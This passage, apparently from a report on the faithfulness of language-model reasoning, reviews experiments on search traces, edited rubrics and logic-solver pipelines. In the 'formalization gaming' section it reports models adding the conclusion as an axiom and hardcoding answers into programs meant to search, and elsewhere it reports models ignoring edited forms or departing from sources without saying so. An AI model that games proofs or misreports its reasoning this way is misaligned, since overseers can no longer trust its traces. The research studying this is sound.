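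Dependence can also be limited to part of a trace. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language models playing four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The models wrote out possible moves, the opponent's replies and sometimes further moves. The experimenters deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again:

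- Deleting the closing statement of the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.
- Deleting the whole discussion of the chosen move as well changed it in 32% to 60% of turns.
- Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%.
- Restoring the deeper lookahead too made almost no further difference.

The long sequences of replies hardly affected the choice, though a reader would probably take them for the most careful part of the reasoning. However, the restored paragraphs may already have contained a verdict that the model reached with the help of the deeper analysis.

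### Making the trace the answer

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026), models receive facts and rules in English and have to prove a given statement. Each step names the rule and the earlier statements it relies on. The models give no answer apart from the proof, which scores zero if any step it needs is wrong.

Researchers used A* to search for short proofs and trained small Llama models (1 billion and 3 billion parameters) to imitate its steps. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct proofs and, in some versions, gave efficient ones a larger reward. On one set of problems, the larger model's share of correct proofs rose from almost zero to 93.5% at best. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much bigger model that was given only examples in its prompt, reached 79.6%.

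Unlike the maze models, which could earn a reward for a correct route after a faulty search, these models cannot earn one for a faulty proof. But following A* closely was not always best. On problems with many more possible steps, models that imitated the most efficient search found fewer correct proofs than models that imitated a less informed one. The method also requires a program that can judge every step. The method makes the written proof reliable but does not reveal how the network chose each line.

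### The five questions applied to search traces

1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* "Create" and "close" have exact meanings for the checker, but a model can write them without following those meanings. In the swapped loop-free model, the first error was usually closing a cell that was not open (59% of traces) or entering a wall (31%). Each of these steps looks the same as a valid one until someone compares it with the maze.

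2. *Does the answer depend on them?* Nobody has established this for the maze models. Dalton's work shows why testing single steps can mislead. Blocking the final model's access to a step that used a carried digit disrupted its sums no more than blocking a random step. Blocking the preceding step too, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted them more than blocking a random pair. The model could apparently recover the digit as long as one of the two steps remained.

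3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* The swapped models' steps reveal nothing about how they found the route. Even useful steps may leave out work inside the network. Dalton could predict from the models' internal activity, before they wrote any reasoning, whether a column would receive a carry. The predictions were right 71% to 74% of the time, against 57% for always guessing the more common outcome. Attempts to change the answer by altering this internal information mostly failed, so it is unclear whether the models used it.

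4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* A single step is easy to read, but only a program can realistically check thousands of them. Checking the answer, as Kambhampati and colleagues advise, is simple for a maze because anyone can follow the route and see whether it hits a wall. It is much harder for the pneumonia patient, since no program can confirm that amoxicillin is right and the doctor needs the reasons in order to judge.

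5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* Not always. Across the five kinds of maze, 8.2% of the loop-free model's responses and 6.7% of the random-wall model's contained a legal search followed by a different route from the one the search had found. In the proofs by Opedal and colleagues' models, this gap cannot arise.

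## Checklists, rubrics and queries: what happens when someone edits them

Suppose a chemistry teacher uses a language model to grade exam answers. The model marks eight rubric items true or false and then gives a grade, which should equal the number of true items. The teacher disagrees with one mark, changes it from true to false, and expects the grade to drop from 7 to 6.

In schema-guided reasoning, developers fix a form in advance, such as a rubric, a checklist or a query, and the model has to fill it in before it answers. The form can improve answers. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) reports that adding a reasoning field raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on a classification task by 14.6 to 17.5 percentage points. The form is also attractive for oversight because people can edit it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports a user study in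 which people felt more in control of an agent when they could edit its individual steps than when they had to write a whole new prompt.

That feeling is justified only if the edits work. The maze experiments tested whether the written steps were valid, but not whether editing them changed the routes. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of editing test on forms filled in by 12 open models.

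### Edits with a known right answer

They chose four tasks in which the completed form fixes the answer exactly, so every edit has one correct consequence:

- **Grading** (1,233 cases): the model fills in a rubric for a student's chemistry answer and gives a grade. Flipping an item changes the grade.
- **Fact-checking** (178 cases): the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, using explanations in the prompt, and decides whether the claim is supported or refuted. Flipping answers reverses the verdict.
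- **Table-checking** (1,252 cases): the model writes a query that tests a statement against a table, and reports the result. Swapping a column or an operator changes the result.
- **Code-tracing** (788 cases): the model lists the values of the variables as a short Python program runs, and then gives the output. Changing a value changes the output.

Each test went through four steps:

1. The model filled in the form and answered.
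2. If the form contained mistakes, the experimenters replaced it with the correct one. If it was already correct, they put in an error.
3. They gave the model the same task again, with the edited form in place as though the model had written it.
4. The model had to write its answer immediately, with no room for working.

The 12 models came from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families and had between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. The experimenters switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode so that all the models worked the same way.

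### Two measures and a small rubric

Let *C* be the rule that turns a form into an answer. The model's own form is *m* and its answer is *y*. After the edit, these become *m*′ and *y*′. Somov and colleagues use two main measures:

agreement before the edit = share of cases where *y* = *C*(*m*)

agreement before and after = share of cases where *y* = *C*(*m*) and *y*′ = *C*(*m*′)

A model that chose the grade first and filled in the rubric to match would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

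In one of the paper's examples, a student explains why it takes more energy to remove each further electron from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B marks seven items true and gives a 7. The experimenters flip one item, and the model gives a 6. For another student, the model marks four items true but gives a 6. When the experimenters supply the correct rubric, with two true items, it gives a 2. (The paper describes the original rubric as supporting a 6, but only four of its items are true.) An invented third student completes the table:

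| Student | True items before | Grade before | True items after | Grade after | Agrees before | Agrees before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| Third (invented) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | Yes | No |

The rubric and the grade agree for 2/3 of the students before the edit, but for only 1/3 both before and after it. The third student accounts for the difference, because that student's rubric seemed to be the basis for the grade but no longer matched it after the edit.

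### How often the answer followed the edit

Somov and colleagues put the average gap at about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Averaging all 12 models in their main table gives slightly higher figures for two of them:

| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | Agreement before and after | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 |
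| Table-checking | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Code-tracing | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 |

The gap exaggerates the effect of editing because the stricter measure requires a correct result both before and after the edit. Suppose a model miscounts 30% of rubrics at random, whether or not they have been edited. Its result would match the rubric 70% of the time before the edit and 70% of the time after it, but it would match both times in only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. The gap would be 21 points even though editing had no effect.

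Comparing agreement before and after the edit avoids this problem. In grading, agreement barely fell, so miscounting probably explains much of that gap. In fact-checking and code-tracing, it fell by about 15 points. In table-checking it rose, because the models' answers often failed to match even their own queries.

Results also varied widely between models. The largest, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own code traces in 74% of cases but with both the original and the edited trace in only 16%, a gap of 58 points. The smallest Qwen model had a gap of 13 points on this task. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama-3.1 70B had a gap of 17. In grading, the three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points.

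Somov and colleagues explain the contrast by whether a model can do the task without the form. Take this short program from the paper:

1. Set *y* to *x* + 1.
2. Return *y* × 2.

For *x* = 3, the trace should contain *y* = 4, and the output is 8. The experimenters change the trace to *y* = 7, which implies an output of 14. A capable model can still ignore the trace and work out 8 from the program, but it is harder to reach a grade without adding up the rubric scores.

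### Corrections worked less well than planted errors

Adding an error to a correct form changed the answer as it should more often than correcting a faulty form did. The difference was clearest in grading and table-checking and smallest in fact-checking.

This is the opposite of what oversight needs, because a teacher who corrects a rubric is less likely to get the right grade than someone who introduces an error is to get the wrong one. But the comparison is not entirely fair. The experimenters could correct a form only where the model had filled it in wrongly, and those were probably the harder cases. Testing both kinds of edit on equally difficult cases would show how much it matters whether an edit corrects an error or introduces one.

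It is also debatable whether a model should follow every edit. In the program above, 14 counts as the faithful answer, but the program actually returns 8. Ignoring a false step can be useful, and von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, treat it as a strength. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts and random text into the reasoning of nine open models, on problems that every model had already solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger models recovered more reliably, but some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

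As in Jia and Mu's experiment, the drawback is that the model may also ignore a valid correction. To accept a teacher's edit and still resist an accidental error, it needs some indication of who made the change.

### Stronger instructions and further training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that someone may have edited the form. Somov and colleagues tried two versions of this instruction. In the milder one, they told the model that the form might have changed and that it took priority over the original material. In the stronger one, they called the form "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even when it contradicted common sense, and told the model that only compliance mattered.

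The effect was small and uneven. Across the 12 models, agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.48 in grading and from 0.46 to 0.51 in fact-checking with the stronger version. In fact-checking, agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B. The largest model's agreement fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but its accuracy also dropped to zero on a question with only two possible answers, so it had probably stopped answering in the required format.

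*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) reports that open reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning in fewer than 25% of cases on one benchmark.

Somov and colleagues also trained two models on pairs of responses to edited forms. In each pair, one response followed the edit and the other kept the original answer, and training made the first kind more likely. This is called preference training, and it helped more than instructions did:

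| Agreement before and after | Qwen-3 8B: original | Qwen-3 8B: trained | Llama-3.1 8B: original | Llama-3.1 8B: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Table-checking | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Code-tracing | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Higher accuracy and closer agreement between a model and its own checklists don't show that such training has made the checklists more reliable. On fact-checking, Qwen-3 8B's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and its agreement with its own checklists rose from 0.72 to 0.93. But it followed edits no better than before, so the gap between agreeing with its own checklists and following edited ones grew from 41 points to 64.

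### Letting a program compute the answer

The most effective remedy was to have a program take the final step instead of the model. In grading, the model still marked the rubric but then had to pass the marks to a small program as a list, such as [True, False, True]. The program counted the true items, and its result became the grade. The other three tasks had similar tools.

Somov and colleagues tested this with eight models. In most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 0.03, or three points. The main exceptions were small models on the grading task. Gemma-2 2B kept a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B a gap of 18, apparently because they had trouble writing a correct call to the program. Developers could avoid this problem by sending the edited form straight to the program, so that the model doesn't have to copy it. The grade would then depend on the rubric by construction,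 as MYCIN's conclusions depended on its rules.

The tool secures the step from form to answer, but it does nothing to make the form true. On average, using the tool reduced accuracy in three of the four tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 28% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 59% | 50% |
| Table-checking | 49% | 28% |
| Code-tracing | 40% | 30% |

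A likely reason is that a model could ignore a bad query it had written and still judge the statement correctly from the table, whereas the program ran the query and returned a wrong answer. Faulty calls to the program may also account for some of the loss.

In the grading results, the completed rubrics were often wrong. Without the tool, Qwen3-235B's grades matched its own rubrics in 83% of cases, but only 36% of its grades were right. So in at least 47% of cases, the model added up its marks correctly but still gave the wrong grade, which means at least one mark was wrong. Better arithmetic cannot correct those marks, so someone has to compare them with the student's answer.

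People may have to check the rubric's wording too. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model drafted rubrics for judging software repairs, and developers revised them. In nine of them, the developers had to remove factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug or an invented explanation.

### Inability or bypass

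Somov and colleagues give two explanations for why the tool closed the gap. The first is inability, meaning that the model tried to follow the edited form but could not compute the answer without the tool. The second is bypass, meaning that the model could have followed the form but took its answer from the original material. In their conclusion they favour inability and call the gap "largely computational", but in discussing code-tracing they say that the failure was active bypass.

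The tool experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it spares the model the computation and also changes the task from answering a question to copying a form. A model that copies an edited trace correctly might still ignore it when asked for the output directly.

In grading, inability is the better explanation, because models often miscounted their own rubrics even before the edits, and agreement hardly changed afterwards. In code-tracing, bypass is the more convincing explanation for the largest model. Doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4, so a model that read its answers off the traces should have done about as well after the edit.

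Members of the same group later found a clearer case of bypass. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write each solution as a graph of calculations that a program could run. The models also had to state the answer themselves. One set of school mathematics problems kept its original wording but gave the arithmetic signs new meanings, which the prompt explained. For example, "+" could mean "add the numbers and subtract 2", so 3 + 4 = 5.

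With Qwen3-4B, running the graph gave the right answer under the new meanings in 44.3% of cases. The model's stated answer was right in only 0.2% of cases, but it matched the answer to the original problem in 42%. The model had evidently learned many of those original answers in training and repeated them when its graph gave a different answer, even though training rewarded stated answers that matched the graph.

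The models' inability to do the new arithmetic may also have contributed. It was hard to do without working, and a model that cannot compute an answer may fall back on one it remembers. The same training did help on problems where no memorised answer interfered. On a set of computer-generated problems, the share of cases that passed the test before and after an edit rose from 44% to 48%. On competition mathematics it rose from 21% to 40%, although the models had probably seen some of those problems before.

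### Reasoning models and closed models

*Breaking the Chain* tested only open models with no reasoning mode switched on, so it leaves out the models people use most. Senatorov and colleagues tested even smaller models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The closest test on larger reasoning models used ordinary text instead of forms. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted the result as faithful if the argument had some effect and the model did not change its position without explanation, so a model could pass by openly pointing out the flaw.

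Across 12 open models, 49.7% of results failed. Qwen3-32B passed in 73% of cases, but OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b passed in 27.5%. The models did best on legal questions and worst on code and mathematics, where they often corrected the error without mentioning it. Two model families became less faithful when reinforcement learning followed training on worked examples, with pass rates falling from 60% to 46% and from 61% to 51%.

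Han and colleagues explain that closed models are hard to test in this way because providers often block changes to a model's reasoning. When the experimenters put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models tended to treat it as a remark from the user.

This is a problem for the experiment, but it may be good for the teacher. The tests disguised each edit to a form as the model's own text, whereas a teacher's correction would normally reach the model as a message from a person. A clearly labelled correction might work better, especially with a recent model that has room to reason.

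Some evidence suggests that closed models also override material they have been told to use. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), three models had to work faithfully from sources they disagreed with. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning dismissed the source as misinformation before the model departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81% of cases. A model could also override a teacher's correction to a checklist if it judged the correction wrong, although this evidence comes from source documents rather than checklists.

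### The five questions applied to checklists and rubrics

1. *Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?* People usually write the items, but the model decides which ones apply. Software can force the model to put "True" or "False" after every item, which guarantees a complete form and not a correct one. The scoring rule can also distort an item's meaning. The silicon rubric has separate items for "correctly explains" and "partially explains", and in the experiment each was worth one point.

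2. *Does the answer depend on them?* It does when a program computes the answer from the form. Otherwise, it depends on the task as much as on the model: Qwen-3 32B scored 0.75 on the stricter measure in grading and 0.24 in code-tracing. Edits to the text may also overstate dependence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had Qwen3-4B look up chains of invented facts. Editing a written step changed the answer as predicted in 88% of cases, but replacing the network's internal values for that step did so in 77%. Part of the difference probably comes from the second method, since replacing the values for the original fact worked in only 83%.

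3. *Do they record everything that mattered?* The model still sees the student's answer, the claim or the program, and nothing in the form shows how much it relied on them. In fact-checking, models were right in 82% of cases without a checklist, so they clearly had another way to reach the verdict. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) adds that models often seem to settle on an answer before they finish writing their reasoning, in which case the later entries may only fill in the form.

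4. *Can a person read them and act on them?* A rubric of eight items is easy to read, but one edit may not be enough. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), experimenters changed a single fact in an AI agent's finished reasoning, so that it now listed a file as unlocked. The agent was supposed to move the file if it was unlocked, but the old conclusion, "don't touch", was still in the text, and the agent left the file alone. Across the whole experiment, such edits changed whether the agent moved the file in only one case. A user who corrects a step therefore also has to delete whatever the model concluded from it, or have the model write those conclusions again.

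5. *Does the answer the user receives follow from them?* Often it does not, even before anyone edits the form. On average, 37% of grades did not match the model's own rubric, and 71% of table-checking results did not match the model's own query. A teacher can catch a wrong total by counting the true items. For a query, the user needs a program to run it.

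## Language models that hand problems to a logic solver

A program can reliably add up the scores in a rubric that a language model has filled in. Since 2023, researchers have given programs much more of the reasoning. The model translates a whole question into logic, and a solver works out what follows. The solver's result depends only on the formulas it receives, so the weak point is the translation, which can change the question's meaning without looking wrong.

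### Three steps from question to answer

The method works as follows:

1. **Formalize:** a language model rewrites the question as formulas or code.
2. **Solve:** a solver determines what follows from them.
3. **Report:** a language model or a small program turns the solver's verdict into an answer for the user.

Three papers from 2023 established the approach. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model break a question into smaller ones in English and write code for each. An ordinary interpreter then ran the code to get the answer. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) used different solvers for different kinds of problems, such as one for puzzles about the order of books on a shelf and another for questions about facts and rules. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) used Prover9, which proves statements in first-order logic,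 the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Their model translated each problem into logic ten times, and they took the most common verdict as the answer.

Solvers helped most where the deductions were long and the language was simple. With LINC, GPT-4 got 98.3% of answers right on ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems with many short premises. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural English, it got 72.5%, about the same as the 75.3% it reached by reasoning in ordinary text. The solver prevented mistakes in deduction, but translating the problems into logic introduced other mistakes.

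Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing the reasoning as faithful provided that the formulation is correct. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge it, guaranteeing only the solving stage and calling the translation stage "still opaque".

When a formula had a syntax error and would not run, Logic-LM used the model's own written reasoning to answer instead of the solver. On questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulas ran. The solver was right on 60% of those, so it contributed about 20 percentage points to an overall accuracy of 43%. More than half of the correct answers therefore came from the model's written reasoning, which the solver was supposed to replace.

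Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the model so it could repair its formulas. The share of formulas that ran rose to 39.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. An error message can help a model fix a formula's syntax, but it doesn't show whether the model wrote "above" where it should have written "below", a mistake GPT-4 made in one of their examples.

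### A valid proof from an added premise

Suppose a hospital guideline recommends amoxicillin for patients who have bacterial pneumonia and are not allergic to penicillin. The doctor's patient has bacterial pneumonia, and the file does not mention allergies. A faithful translation would be:

1. For every *x*: Pneumonia(*x*) ∧ ¬Allergic(*x*) → Amoxicillin(*x*)
2. Pneumonia(patient)

Conclusion to test: Amoxicillin(patient)

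The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". To test the conclusion, a solver searches for a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds one, a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy who does not get the drug, so the conclusion does not follow. Its opposite does not follow either, since the patient may have no allergy. The verdict is "uncertain", which is correct and should prompt the doctor to ask about allergies.

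Now suppose the model adds a line while translating:

3. ¬Allergic(patient)

The solver no longer finds a counterexample, and its verdict becomes "true". Every step of the proof is valid, but the proof can't be relied on for this patient because nobody knows whether line 3 is true. The solver treats all three lines alike, whether they came from the guideline, from the file or from no source at all.

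A model could also add the conclusion itself, Amoxicillin(patient), as a premise. The proof would then only repeat that premise, and the same method could "prove" that the patient needs any other drug.

Banning additions would not solve the problem, because ordinary language leaves many premises unstated. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry has read *Walden*. Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gains knowledge because the translation omitted that Harry is a person, which a human reader assumes without noticing. A model has to add some premises to reach such conclusions, but if it adds them freely, it will prove things that are false. The solver treats additions such as Person(Harry) and ¬Allergic(patient) alike, so a user who has to judge them needs to see them listed separately from the translated premises.

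### Programs that already contain the answer

Reasoning models write a long text before they produce a formula, and they may solve the problem in that text. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three such models to write programs for scheduling meetings, planning routes, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. They instructed the models to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the models worked on the solution anyway.

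This was usually just wasted effort, because the program then searched for the answer afresh. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, about 9%, took something from the model's own solution:

- 47 simply printed an answer that the model had already worked out.
- 88 computed an answer, but with some of the decisions fixed in advance.
- 28 searched in an order chosen so that they would arrive at the model's answer.

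In the first group, the user's answer depends on the program only because the answer is written into it, and nothing has checked that answer against the constraints. The usual test looks only at the output. All 26 comparable programs in this group passed it when the model's own solution was right, and all 19 were wrong when that solution was wrong. Programs that did their own search recovered from a wrong solution in 32% of 84 cases, which is a real but modest benefit. In 37 of the 84, they printed the same wrong answer as the model.

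Warnings in the prompt reduced the share of text devoted to solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the data worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the solving without lowering accuracy, and a model that never sees the values cannot write the answer into the program. They tested this method with two models on meeting and route problems, where the data are easy to separate from the rules. The pneumonia case is similar, since a model could translate the guideline without seeing the patient's file and so could not adjust the rule to suit the patient.

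### Testing whether models game the translation

The amoxicillin example shows that a model could obtain a proof by changing the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models do this. They define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation, intentional or not, that lets a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not.

The experimenters gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain, and write their reasoning in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, the premises become axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. Each model had up to three attempts at a problem and received error messages between attempts. The experimenters ran every condition three times.

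In the one-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. The experimenters used three versions of the prompt. The first left the answer open. The second required the model to prove a particular answer or report failure, and the experimenters ran it once for "true" and once for "false". The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

In the two-stage design, a first request produced the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder where the proof should go. A second request supplied this translation along with the original question, and told the model to fill in the proof without changing anything else. The table compares the two designs on FOLIO, using the open-ended version of the one-pass prompt:

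| | GPT-5: one pass | GPT-5: two stages | DeepSeek-R1: one pass | DeepSeek-R1: two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output compiled | 98.2% | 81.6% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Correct answers among those | 85.3% | 69.9% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| "True" and "false" answers that were right | 93.8% | 70.5% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Problems with the same answer in all three runs | 93.6% | 71.9% | 92.1% | 68.3% |

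### Little gaming in one pass

Across all the one-pass conditions, between 87% and 99% of outputs compiled, meaning Lean accepted them. But a file can compile without proving anything. The prompt's example of an "uncertain" answer, for instance, contained only axioms and a comment that no proof was possible.

The models' behavior when they could not find a proof is better evidence. When free to choose their answer, they answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases. When the prompt asked them to prove the wrong answer, they mostly reported failure. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models showed no systematic gaming in one pass, even with a prompt designed to encourage it.

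To look for individual cases, they had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers. It found 95 faithful. A faithful translation and a valid proof should give the right answer, so in those 95 cases the test set's answer may have been wrong, the judge may have missed an error, or the model may have reported something other than what it had proved.

The paper contains examples of all three. In one FOLIO story, James works in the lab according to one premise but not according to another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a faithful translation lets a model prove both the conclusion and its opposite. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems in FOLIO and excluded them when counting the problems on which a model had proved both answers. The count was at most four for either model under any prompt.

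The hint raised the share of wrong answers with an unfaithful translation from 16% to about 35%, though these figures represent only 12 and 17 cases. The finding that gaming is rare in one pass therefore seems sound for these two models, but the count would have missed most unfaithful translations that led to correct answers.

### Added axioms and mistranslated premises in two stages

Separating the stages should make cheating harder, because the second request starts from a fixed translation. GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, about 12%. Kim and colleagues set aside two that involved faulty problems and had the judge classify the other 105:

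- 59 added the conclusion itself.
- 17 added common knowledge that was not in the premises.
- 13 added an invented fact.
- 12 added a contradiction.
- 4 were of other kinds, including two that the judge considered faithful.

The added axioms tended to come after a failed attempt. On problems where GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not in others, it needed an average of 2.06 attempts in runs with an added axiom and 1.31 in runs without one.

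DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs. Its errors came from mistranslating premises in the first stage. The second stage kept the faulty translation, so comparing the stages did not reveal the errors, and the judge missed such errors too.

Two features of the experiment probably encouraged GPT-5's additions. First, the theorem in the first stage always stated the conclusion as given, but in about two thirds of the FOLIO problems that conclusion is false or uncertain. In those cases the theorem had no faithful proof, yet the second request asked for one, although the model could still answer "false" or "uncertain". Second, the only safeguard against changes to the translation was an instruction. The model returned a complete new file, and the software accepted it with any extra axioms included.

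A developer could close that gap by storing the translation and letting the model supply only the proof. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on an instruction to keep the stages separate than against separating them. Storage would not help with DeepSeek-R1's errors, however, because the stored translation would still contain them.

### The Tokyo medals example

Kim and colleagues' Case 177 shows both kinds of failure. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a bridging rule to connect them: whoever wins the most medals at the place where an event is held wins the most medals at that event. People take this rule for granted, but the text does not state it.

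| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the premise | The US won the most medals at a location, Tokyo | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics |
| Translation of the conclusion | The US won the most medals at an event, the last Olympics | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics |
| Change in the second stage | Added the conclusion as an axiom | None |
| Did the proof compile? | Yes | Yes |
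| Reported answer | Uncertain | True |
| Did the checks find the fault? | Yes | No |

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but got stuck, then added the conclusion itself instead of a rule linking the premise to it. DeepSeek-R1 gave the premise the same meaning as the conclusion, which left nothing to prove. Its reasoning text included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

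The test set's answer is "true", so an accuracy test would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong. GPT-5's file is easier for an overseer to check, though, because the added axiom is on its own line. DeepSeek-R1's file is short, consistent and free of visible additions, so a reader would have to compare it with the English text to notice that Tokyo is missing.

GPT-5 also answered "uncertain" although its proof had compiled. Kim and colleagues explain that the model was treating the added axiom as illegitimate. Its answer was more honest than the one the proof supported.

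### The verdict and the sentence the user reads

The whole process has three links:

question → formula → verdict → sentence

The solver guarantees only the middle link. If the formulas are true, any conclusion it proves from them is also true. A language model produces the first link, and often the last, so either can fail even when the solver works perfectly. A better model would fail less often, but the solver would still have no access to the English on either side of the proof.

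The last step, turning the solver's result into an answer, does not need a language model when there are few possible verdicts. Software can check whether the solver proved the conclusion, its opposite or neither, and print "true", "false" or "uncertain". Logic-LM already used fixed rules for its simpler tasks. For puzzles, it sometimes used a language model to turn a result such as "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" into the statement that the convertible is the oldest, but a developer could write a template for that too.

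Printing the verdict directly would have made the Tokyo example worse, though, because the software would have reported "true" based on the axiom GPT-5 added. The software should also list the axioms a proof uses and reject any that are missing from the stored translation. With both measures, the system would have reported GPT-5's conclusion as unproved. It would still have reported DeepSeek-R1's conclusion as true, because that fault lies in the first link.

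### Ways to check a translation

Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, explain why the first link is hard to verify. Whether a formula is equivalent to a sentence depends on the meaning of ordinary language, and a test that a computer can run can only approximate that equivalence. Each of the following checks is such an approximation, and each misses different errors.

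Software can compare the axioms before and after the proof, which is how Kim and colleagues found the axioms GPT-5 had added. This comparison is exact and takes little computation, but it doesn't check whether the first translation is correct. A language model acting as a judge can compare that translation with the English, but the judge in this experiment was unreliable. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores, and the judge accepted it. When the experimenters checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found that it had missed six errors and rejected some correct translations.

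In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate the formula back into English and then into a formula again. A formal tool checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. If they aren't, the method tries to work out which translation failed and repairs only that one. They tested it on Texas laws on transportation and on parks and wildlife. Equivalence is evidence of a faithful translation, but the check can miss some errors. "Max adores the design" would go into English and back unchanged, and a premise that the first translation left out would probably stay out.

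If models translate the same text separately and produce equivalent formulas, a random translation error is unlikely. Disagreement can also reveal a problem in the text itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this method to requirements for medical devices and reports that repeated translation exposes hidden ambiguities. Kim and colleagues saw "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" become a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. The method misses mistakes that all the models share, such as assuming that a patient with no recorded allergy has none.

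LINC's vote among ten translations is a weaker check because it compares their verdicts, not their formulas. Two translations can lead to the same verdict for different reasons, and one or both may be wrong.

A person who knows the subject can notice an assumption that every model shares, but formulas are hard to read. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave reviewers a readable summary of which requests a set of cloud access rules would permit. A program worked out the permitted requests, and a language model simplified the description. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers' accuracy in judging changes to the rules rose from 39% to 93%.

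This suggests that reviewers should see a formula's consequences as well as the formula. A doctor might overlook a missing condition in the amoxicillin rule but would probably object to a summary stating that patients with unknown allergies receive the drug. Review still takes time, so it is better suited to a guideline that a hospital translates once and reuses than to a doctor's one-off question. Reviewers also make mistakes. Lyu and colleagues asked people to rate the reasoning behind correct answers, and on questions about family relationships, every chain of reasoning the raters rejected turned out to be acceptable.

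The checks work best together because each misses different errors. Comparing stages catches axioms that a model adds late, and comparing independent translations catches random errors. Neither catches shared assumptions, so the human reviewer has to look for those.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, sells a product that combines several of these methods. The solver does not answer the user's question here. Another language model, such as a company's customer service assistant, writes the answer, and the product checks it against the company's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how it works:

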